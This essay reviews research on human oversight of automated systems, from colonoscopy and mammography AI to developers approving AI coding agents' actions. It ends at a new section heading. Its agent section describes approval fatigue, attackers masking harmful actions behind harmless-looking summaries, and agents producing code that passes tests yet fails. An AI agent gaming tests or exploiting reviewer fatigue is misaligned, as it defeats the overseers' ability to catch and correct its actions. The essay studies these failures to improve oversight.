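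Bainbridge's most radical point is that monitoring may make no sense even for an alert operator, and she calls it "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, but the computer makes them too fast for anyone to check. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the operator's judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, there is little reason to think it is good enough to assess them.

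That may be true of a plant with hundreds of changing variables, but it is less convincing in an office, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A caseworker who could never have found one forged payslip among thousands can still phone the employer to check it once the program has flagged it.

### Missing rare errors without being careless

Even fully attentive people have a reason to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Take the caseworker who overrides half of the wrong flags and 3 per cent of the right ones, and suppose she wants to make as few mistakes as possible. In the signal-detection model, she should set her threshold to catch about 41 per cent of the wrong flags if the program is right 90 per cent of the time, but only about 7 per cent if it is right 99 per cent of the time. She needs stronger evidence to override the better program because a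 flag that looks wrong to her is more likely to be right.

So a falling catch rate doesn't prove that overseers have become complacent. To show that, researchers need evidence that overseers look less carefully or have become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

### The control problem

Some philosophers call the wider difficulty the control problem. The more reliable a system becomes, the harder it is for its supervisor to stay engaged enough to step in when it fails. Fading attention and lost practice contribute to this, and so does speed, since a faulty share-dealing program may make many more trades while a trader works out what has gone wrong. But the argument is mainly about complacency, where the supervisor comes to assume that the system won't fail and stops checking it.

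Complacency affects experts as much as novices, and training mostly fails to reduce it. In a 2010 review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey found that it appeared mainly when people had other work to do at the same time, because they gave their attention to the tasks they still had to do themselves. Adding a second supervisor may not help, since each may leave some of the monitoring to the other.

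People tend to notice more failures when a system fails often. A driver whose car drifts out of its lane every ten minutes will keep her hands on the wheel. The most dangerous systems are therefore those that work well enough for people to trust them but still need supervision.

By this reasoning, an organisation making high-stakes decisions should not assign a person to monitor a system that is right most of the time. It could use a plainly imperfect tool, which keeps people alert, or divide the work so that a person or a program is fully in charge of each part. Otherwise it should wait until the system is clearly better than a competent professional, and then let it decide unsupervised, as drivers do with an automatic gearbox. A person who approved the system's decisions without reading them would then do little harm, because so few would be wrong.

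The recommendation is less safe when a few of the errors are very severe. Suppose caseworkers wrongly delay 5,000 payments in every 100,000 claims. A program makes only 1,000 mistakes in the same number of claims, but ten of them cut someone off for so long that they lose their home. If losing a home is as bad as 500 delayed payments, the program does more harm than the caseworkers, equal to about 6,000 delays rather than 5,000.

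The office might not find this out in advance. If the program made a severe error in one of every 10,000 claims on average, a test on 10,000 past claims would have a 37 per cent chance of turning up none. The office would have to test about 30,000 claims without finding a severe error to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. "Clearly better than people" therefore has to mean less harmful, which is hardest to measure for the rarest harms.

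If the argument about complacency is right, a human monitor will probably miss most of the ten severe errors too, so a better remedy is to stop the program from causing that kind of harm at all. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after accidents, took this approach in a system it planned in 2018. The corporation receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them. The program could accept straightforward claims but not decline any, and it sent the rest to staff. If the program made a mistake, the corporation might pay for treatment it didn't owe, but no injured person would lose cover because of the program alone. A benefits office could do the same by letting its program clear claims but not flag them, although such a program couldn't detect fraud by itself.

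### Do doctors lose their skills?

Direct evidence that professionals get worse after working with AI comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Doctors remove growths called adenomas because they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

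Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. After that, whether the software was on depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction, leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

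Before the software was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. After that, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations on days when it was off, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. Fortune (2025) reported that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on the software.

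But other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the vacant appointments to patients on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The mix of patients also changed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. The doctors may also have hurried. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which could make a large difference to what they found. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those early rates had been unusually high by chance.

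With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it arrived. A loss of unaided skill does not easily explain this result, because the software should have made up for some or all of that loss. The doctors may have become less careful even when they had its help, or these patients may have had fewer adenomas. If the patients did have fewer adenomas, some or all of the apparent loss of skill might not be real.

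The timing also makes a loss of skill unlikely. These doctors had been practising for nearly 28 years on average. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced people would not change much in a few months, so ordinary drift can't explain the fall. But the same argument makes it less likely that three months of AI eroded their skills. The researchers themselves suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which is more a loss of effort than of ability. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected a computer to help.

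*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, and treats that finding as an early signal. A later, larger study did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

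| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after it stopped using the software differed significantly from its rate before. The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. That limits what the study can show about experienced doctors, since people who never came to depend on a tool are unlikely to get worse without it. The doctors also judged polyp size by eye, and three of the inexperienced ones performed no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase.

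Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any decline might therefore disappear once people know they are working on their own again. Automation could even improve trainees' skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies, though the study assessed only six people.

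If the Polish result is real, it also makes it harder to show that a system is clearly better than people and should take over their decisions. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials of detection software may have compared it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using AI, which would make the software look better than it is. A fair comparison requires people who still do the whole job without the system, and after a few years an organisation may not have any.

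### Supervising an AI agent

A doctor using detection software still looks at the whole bowel, but a developer supervising an AI agent may see very little of what it does. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, which might include reading files, editing code, running commands and contacting other services. Many coding agents ask permission before some of these actions, which makes the developer a human in the loop.

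Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing current agents is close to unmanageable. A developer supervising one has her own work to finish, but she also has to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done, and foresee what each command might break. When the requests for approval keep coming, she stops paying close attention to them. This approval fatigue differs from the boredom of watching a screen where nothing happens, because the requests are constant but the right answer is nearly always yes.

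According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which make agents, identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to approve individual actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attackers to exploit this fatigue, by wearing reviewers down with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

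The checking time required per hour is roughly the number of actions, times the share that needs approval, times the minutes a proper check takes. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour, asks permission for a tenth of them, and each request takes two minutes to check, then each hour of its work requires two hours of checking.

| Actions per hour | Share needing approval | Minutes per check | Minutes of review per hour |
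|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (one agent) | 10% | 2 | 120 |
| 600 (one agent) | 10% | 0.25 | 15 |
| 600 (one agent) | 1.25% | 2 | 15 |
| 2,400 (four agents) | 10% | 2 | 480 |

At two minutes a request, one agent would keep two people busy full-time, and four agents would need eight. If the developer can spare only 15 minutes an hour for one agent, she can give each request 15 seconds, or the agent can seek approval for only 1.25 per cent of its actions and carry out more than 590 an hour without asking. If one request in 100 is dangerous, then at two minutes each she would spend, on average, about three hours and 20 minutes approving harmless requests for every dangerous one.

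*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails. The developer keeps clicking, the log records her approval, and the agent's work is mostly fine. Slowing the agent down would help. Bainbridge thought a computer should work at a pace its operator can follow if she has to check its decisions in detail. But people use agents largely because they are fast.

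For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits on what it could do and working out a plan with it. They also watched it as it ran and reviewed the result. They wanted oversight to be efficient rather than perfect, and some treated code as correct if it passed its tests.

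That shortcut saves a lot of reading, but agents sometimes write code that passes its tests and still doesn't work. Drawing on the same interviews, Mitchell and colleagues add that developers relied on an agent's plan to tell them what it would do. The developers also became distant from code they had not written, which made even simple problems harder to find and fix.

Dhanorkar and colleagues chose to interview heavy users, who probably understand agents better than most people. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews show which shortcuts developers take, but not how many errors they miss as a result or whether their skills have declined.

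Mitchell and colleagues make the larger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They rely partly on studies of people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who checked an AI's work. Someone who lets a chatbot write her essay gets no practice at writing, but an editor who corrects essays all day may well get better at writing. The claim is most plausible for a developer who only clicks "approve", because she practises neither programming nor checking. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that developers of AI systems may use people's feedback to train later agents, so that careless approvals affect how those agents behave.

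### Is the cause human attention or the job?

A person who watches a quiet display for hours will lose concentration. No designer can change that, but her employer chooses to give her that task. Bainbridge blamed the job, arguing that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone actively running the process can do.

Some of the evidence supports her. People notice more failures when they trust the system less, so they have not lost the ability to notice. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues told participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and those participants showed less automation bias. A fixed limit of human attention would not give way to a change in instructions. (Parasuraman and Manzey caution that the result is not conclusive.)

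But giving overseers more to do will help only if the extra work exercises the skills they need for oversight. Complacency is worst when people have other tasks, and Bainbridge suspected that even operators running a plant by hand notice changes only in the variables they use. A caseworker who spends her mornings interviewing claimants may be happier, but she won't check flags better in the afternoon unless the interviews involve the same kind of judgement.

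Bainbridge proposed that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. Aviation uses both methods. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend something similar for hospitals in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study. They expect doctors to practise a task less when software does it reliably and to spend the time on other parts of the examination, but argue that this is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. They propose regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

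However, the Polish doctors already had regular practice without AI. The software was off for 648 of their 1,382 examinations in the second period, and detection fell in those 648. If AI caused the fall, alternating days were not enough to prevent it, and if it didn't, the study gives hospitals no reason to schedule days without AI. The separate records would be useful either way, because a hospital could see a decline and respond to it.

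Aviation hasn't fully solved the problem either. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research showing that heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Practice also can't prepare people for faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

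No amount of practice would prepare operators for some failures. If a plant could fail within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can erase a company's database faster than a developer can read the command. Requiring the developer to approve each command gives her a chance to stop it only if she still reads the requests.

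## Can a better-designed task or screen make oversight work?

A developer who approves an agent's requests without reading them can still stop the agent, but she no longer knows when she should. A better screen might show her when to intervene. Researchers have tested several redesigns, mostly on doctors, and the results depend heavily on what the overseer lacked before the redesign.

### What an overseer needs

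Sterz and colleagues treat oversight as a way of reducing risk and argue that it works only if the overseer meets four conditions. She needs *causal power*, meaning that her actions can change the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A caseworker's power to reject a flag is also a pseudo-option if the program flags the same claim again overnight. The overseer also needs *epistemic access*, meaning that she knows enough to recognise a risk and how to reduce it. She needs *self-control*, meaning that she can choose any course open to her and follow it through. People can lose self-control through no fault of their own, for example if they monitor a fleet of driverless cars and the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk and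 not just finish her work on time.

In this account, a person who has power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for what happens, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An office that hides the hospital letter from its caseworker can neither expect effective oversight from her nor fairly blame her.

The conditions are close to true by definition, since someone who has the power to prevent a harm, knows how, is able to act and wants to will normally prevent it. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as enough knowledge, because knowing which of 1,000 flags are wrong is most of the job. But the conditions help to identify what a remedy doesn't fix. A new screen can give the caseworker more information and perhaps help her concentrate, but it can't give her the authority to reject a flag or a reason to want to, which depend on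 her employer.

One overseer may not be able to meet all four conditions. Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework separates the task, which includes the AI and the people who use it, from the oversight of that task, which has its own staff and tools. For example, when software looks for bleeding in head scans, the radiologist who reads the scan with its help is part of the task. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for changes in the software's accuracy are part of the oversight.

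Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. Real-time overseers correct or stop individual outputs. Systemic overseers review many outputs over days or weeks and change the software, the task or the way people work. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. A systemic overseer could find the hiring bias that a recruiter misses because she sees only one pair of candidates at a time.

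The framework is a proposal and has no trial results yet. The trials concern narrower changes, mostly to what one person sees and when.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

Giving an overseer more information about a recommendation doesn't always help her judge it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, reviews experiments on explanations and reports that they can make people accept a recommendation more readily even when it is wrong. A caseworker who reads that the program flagged a claim "because income rose and the address changed" may feel that she knows whether the claim is fraudulent, when she has only learned why the program flagged it.

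Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance on the AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. If the program highlights two payslips from different employers that carry the same serial number, the caseworker can check that in ten seconds. If it lists forty weighted factors, she would have to investigate the claim from scratch to check them, so she will probably either trust the list or ignore it.

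When a check is easy, the caseworker also doesn't need to know whether the explanation describes what actually led the program to flag the claim, because the serial numbers either match or they don't. This matters now that language models write their own explanations.

Designers can sometimes make an AI's output easier to check by changing its form. In a data analysis experiment that *AI Watchdog* also describes, users were better at verifying and steering the AI's work when it appeared as a series of smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. Leaving people more of the work was less successful. People who received part of an AI's solution relied on wrong answers less than people who received no explanation, but those who received the complete solution did better still.

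### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think for themselves before or while they see a system's advice. The caseworker might have to record her own verdict before the program's flag appears, or write down one reason the flag could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists interrupt habit and a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

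People who commit to an answer before seeing the program's can compare the two and at least notice a disagreement. If they see the program's answer first, they may just look for reasons to agree with it. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing has reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations have.

The designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones that people found most frustrating and cumbersome. They also slow down every case, including those the program gets right. If recording a verdict adds 30 seconds to each of 1,000 flags, the caseworker spends more than eight extra hours. If the program is right 99 per cent of the time, ten of those flags are wrong, so she spends an extra 50 minutes for each wrong flag, even if she catches all ten. A manager with a backlog will be tempted to switch the feature off.

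Forcing also failed outright in an experiment cited in *AI Watchdog*, in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. All three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants who scored low on "need for cognition", the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking.

Forcing can cause another problem even when it makes people think, because they may form a wrong first answer and then defend it. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who initially disagreed with a correct AI took its advice only about a third of the time. Forcing is a sensible remedy for people who accept too much advice, but it could worsen the problem for those who already accept too little.

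### Evidence instead of an answer

A program can also leave out the recommendation, so that the person has none to rubber-stamp. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses a hypothesis and the program supplies evidence for and against it. The program may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person decides which to explore. A caseworker could ask what supports fraud and what supports an honest mistake, and the program would list the changed address as evidence of fraud and the hospital stay as evidence of a mistake.

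Two tests of the idea had different results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments that compared this approach with a recommendation plus explanation, and with an explanation alone. People who saw evidence for and against made more accurate decisions than people who received recommendations, and relied less on wrong advice but also slightly less on good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement. The program showed evidence only when people asked for it, and they engaged with it very little, so they thought much as they would have with an ordinary recommendation.

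The second result points to a weakness in Miller's proposal, which relies on people wanting to investigate. An overseer with a long queue may not want to. Showing her the evidence automatically would remove one obstacle, but it would not ensure that she reads it.

A finding from the more favourable experiments also worries me. Participants who used the evidence-based design focused more on the program's evidence and less on their own background knowledge. That is fine if the evidence is complete. But a caseworker often adds most when she knows something the program doesn't, such as that the local employer always sends its payslips late, and a screen full of well-organised evidence could draw her attention away from what she knows.

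### A warning about the case in front of you

General warnings, such as the written cautions about risk scores, have done poorly. Telling people that a program is sometimes wrong doesn't help them find its mistakes, but warning them about a particular output might.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. They gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial in Pakistan, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. A control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. The ratings were averages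 from three language models of different families.

Reviewers graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician belonged to. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, faulty advice had lowered scores by 14 points. If the two trials are roughly comparable, the cues recovered about half of that loss, but the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the confidence interval is wide.

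Because the physicians received both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. I suspect most of the benefit came from the traffic light, since the overall accuracy figure is the same for every recommendation, good or bad. If so, the researchers gave the physicians a second error detector rather than just a nudge, and the physicians then had to decide how far to trust it.

The trial probably overstates how well that detector works. The researchers planted the errors, so nothing would have led the three other models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, perhaps because a textbook is out of date or a disease is rare, the other models may well make it too. The physician would then see a green light beside a wrong answer, and might trust that answer more than without the light.

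### Who should answer first?

One possible improvement is to ask doctors for their opinion before they see the machine's. Everett and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. After the physician and the AI had each analysed a written case, the AI produced a table of where they agreed and disagreed, with criticism of each proposed diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

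The 43 physicians who answered first scored 75 per cent before they saw the AI's analysis and 82 per cent afterwards. Those who saw it from the start scored 85 per cent. This three-point difference could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the decisions that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 16).

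Answering first therefore brought no visible benefit. The transcripts suggest this was because the AI tended to follow the physician. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's initial suggestions in 48 per cent of cases where the physician had gone first, compared with 3 per cent where the AI had. Going first protected the physician from the AI's influence, but it also meant that the AI saw the physician's diagnosis and could not give an independent second opinion. Developers could easily fix this by having the AI record its analysis before it receives the physician's.

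Neither arrangement beat the AI alone, which scored 87 per cent in the main analysis and 90 per cent in the abstract. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, the scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. The researchers planted no errors, so better scores don't show that the physicians became better at catching mistakes.

### Physicians and a failing machine

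The most discouraging test of cognitive forcing is a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The figures below are provisional because they come from a short summary in Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), not directly from the trial's paper.

Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered its reliability from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, and finally 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. Only six physicians (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said so.

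In the last block the AI was always wrong, so physicians could answer correctly only by rejecting its output. They must have done so at least 58 per cent of the time, so they were not following it blindly. But most of them had not realised that the AI had failed, and they seem to have judged its outputs case by case when they should have stopped relying on it. Neely does not report how accurately they classified heart sounds unaided, so it is hard to say how many of the remaining mistakes came from the AI and how many from the difficulty of the task.

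Some of the physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last block they did worse than those who saw the AI's answer first (52 per cent against 65), though with only 48 participants that gap may be chance. The result still counts against cognitive forcing, which should help most when the AI's answer is not useful.

One possible explanation is that the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in the last block, so the physicians' own evidence was confusing too, and an independent first answer is only as good as the evidence behind it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, forcing supports self-control, but these physicians lacked epistemic access.

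The trial covered one skill in a laboratory, and 38 per cent of the participants were still in training. Neely also notes that the system failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. A gradual decline would presumably be harder to notice, so this limitation gives little reason to expect better oversight in practice.

Someone working through cases one at a time is badly placed to notice a system deteriorating, but a running count of its errors would show it. At 90 per cent accuracy, 40 cases should contain about four errors, and at 60 per cent about 16. Anyone who compared the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses would see the difference within a few dozen cases. Gaube and colleagues assign this work to systemic oversight, and Neely reports that the trial's researchers also recommend monitoring by the organisation.

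### Breast screening divides the work

All these remedies still have a person review a recommendation. Breast-cancer screening offers evidence about changing that task. In Germany, two radiologists independently read every woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall her for more tests. About six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time looking at healthy breasts.

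*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of AI at 12 German screening sites. The software tagged examinations as normal when its confidence was high, and it provided a "safety net" for those it classified as highly suspicious. If the radiologist read one of these and judged it normal, an alert then appeared, marking the suspicious area and prompting her to reconsider. The software made no prediction on the roughly 39 per cent of examinations that it could not confidently classify either way, so radiologists had no recommendation to follow.

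Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists screened more than 460,000 women. For about 261,000 of them, at least one radiologist used AI support. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They recalled about the same share of women in both groups.

The adjustment matters a good deal, because the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some used it for examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the harder ones, so the comparison group contained more cancers to find. Eisemann and colleagues checked their correction in several ways and got similar results, but random assignment would have avoided the problem. Vara, which makes the AI software, employed some of the researchers.

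The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44 per cent reduction in radiologists' reading work and 29 per cent more cancers detected.

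*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results, published in January 2026. It focuses on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase, so the trial does not establish the 12 per cent reduction that several news reports described. It did establish that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, with far less work for radiologists.

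Screening with AI also detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers eventually found, compared with 73.8 per cent without AI. In both groups, screening cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women.

Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, there should have been roughly 76 fewer interval cancers over the next two years, but there were only 11 fewer. Many of the others might have turned up at the next screening, and finding them earlier could still help. Some might never have harmed the women, in which case AI-supported screening led to unnecessary treatment.

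MASAI's results are more reassuring about this than PRAIM's. In PRAIM, more than half of the extra detections were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and sometimes never do. In MASAI, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones.

### Why dividing the cases can work

Radiologists and the AI disagreed in two ways in PRAIM, with very different outcomes. In some cases, the radiologist saw nothing suspicious, then accepted an alert from the AI. In others, the AI tagged the examination as normal, but a radiologist sent it for discussion.

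| Disagreement in the AI group | Sent for discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw nothing, then accepted the AI's alert | 1,077 | 541 | 204 | about 3 |
| AI tagged as normal, but a radiologist was suspicious | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 | about 95 |

The alerts account for much of the benefit. They led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women screened, which is most of the adjusted gain of one per 1,000, though the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. An alert appeared in only about one examination in 117, and roughly one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, so a radiologist who looks again after an alert has a realistic chance of finding something. If she instead looked again at 2,233 randomly chosen examinations, as many as there were alerts, the Swedish rate suggests that only about four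 of those women would develop an interval cancer.

The safety net is a form of cognitive forcing, since radiologists have to reach their own conclusion before seeing the AI's result. But it interrupts them only when their conclusion differs strongly from that result. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations in the safety net, compared with 16 on those tagged as normal and 30 on the rest. Ordinary forcing would have required extra effort on every examination, although most need none.

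A mistaken alert also did limited damage, because no woman was treated on the agreement of the program and one radiologist alone. Radiologists rejected about half of the alerts they saw. When they accepted one, they sent the case to colleagues, who recalled only about half of those women.

The second row of the table looks much more like conventional oversight, in which people review a machine's high-confidence output and overrule it. These reviews found 20 cancers, though some of the radiologists involved had not seen the tag, and led to 1,885 recalls that found none. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in ordinary screening, recalls would have fallen by 15 per cent, and radiologists would have had 57 per cent fewer examinations to read.

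The normal tag may also have made radiologists less careful. Radiologists in the comparison group, who couldn't see the tags, found 25 cancers among about 107,000 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. The AI group found 20 among about 155,000, just over half the rate. The counts are small and the groups were not random, so the difference may be due to chance or to differences between the groups. Even if the tag did lower vigilance, radiologists missed about one extra cancer per 10,000 examinations because of it, far fewer than the alerts helped them find. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias may even be useful here, because a radiologist who trusts the tag is less likely to recall a healthy woman.

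Dividing the cases therefore works partly by dropping the task that people do badly. Radiologists give most of their attention to doubtful cases, where the AI is least reliable, and the AI checks their work as much as they check its work, so each can find cancers the other missed. This is a better use of both, but it would not meet the aim of a law that requires a person to catch the machine's errors.

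### Do the gains last outside the laboratory?

Of these remedies, only screening has produced clear gains in ordinary work. The trials of nudges, evidence displays and the order of opinions used written cases or other simulated decisions. A physician may study a traffic light carefully over six cases but pay less attention to it after six months of mostly green lights.

Even in screening, the two studies compared radiologists using AI with radiologists without it. Neither compared the combination with the AI alone, so neither can show complementarity.

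There is little evidence on whether these effects last. Both studies recruited women for about 20 months, and Eisemann and colleagues describe their radiologists as still learning to use the system. Radiologists might later become better at judging alerts, or start to read less carefully because they expect an alert if they miss something. MASAI's two years of follow-up tracked outcomes for the women and don't show how the radiologists' habits changed.

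Good results in a trial don't guarantee that people will keep using a tool, either. National Herald's *AI-enabled stethoscopes may boost diagnosis of heart diseases* describes TRICORDER, a British trial of an AI stethoscope in 205 general practices. Patients whom doctors examined with it were about twice as likely to receive a new diagnosis of heart failure, but doctors chose whom to examine. Across all patients, practices that had the device diagnosed heart failure about as often as those that didn't. Many practices used it less over time, blaming the extra steps and its poor connection to their records. People could easily stop using designs that deliberately require more effort, too.

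The boundary between easy and doubtful cases can also shift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. The system did well on past mammograms, but researchers had to reset its thresholds when they ran it alongside normal screening at 12 sites, because the incoming images were different. If nobody had noticed, the system could have sent cases to the wrong readers while the radiologists' screens looked the same as before.

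Sweden also has experienced radiologists and standardised equipment. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian radiology firm, told the news agency PTI that the results would be hard to repeat in India, where equipment and image quality vary widely and there is no national screening programme (Telegraph India). A larger test is under way in England. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

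The benefits office could copy the German arrangement. Caseworkers would decide claims without seeing a score, and the program would issue an alert only when a caseworker was about to refuse a claim that looked clearly honest or pay one that looked clearly fraudulent. A colleague would then review the claim. But Vara set its thresholds using past screenings with known results, and biopsies later showed which alerts had been right. To get equivalent evidence, the office would have to pick a few hundred claims at random each year, including ones that nobody had flagged, and investigate them thoroughly.

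## Can institutions and law supply what a single reviewer lacks?

A caseworker's managers can order an investigation of a few hundred random claims, which she can't do herself. They also decide how many files she gets, what happens if she falls behind, and whether the office uses the program at all. Several critics of human oversight have therefore shifted their focus from the reviewer to her organisation and the laws it must obey.

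### What is the person there to do?

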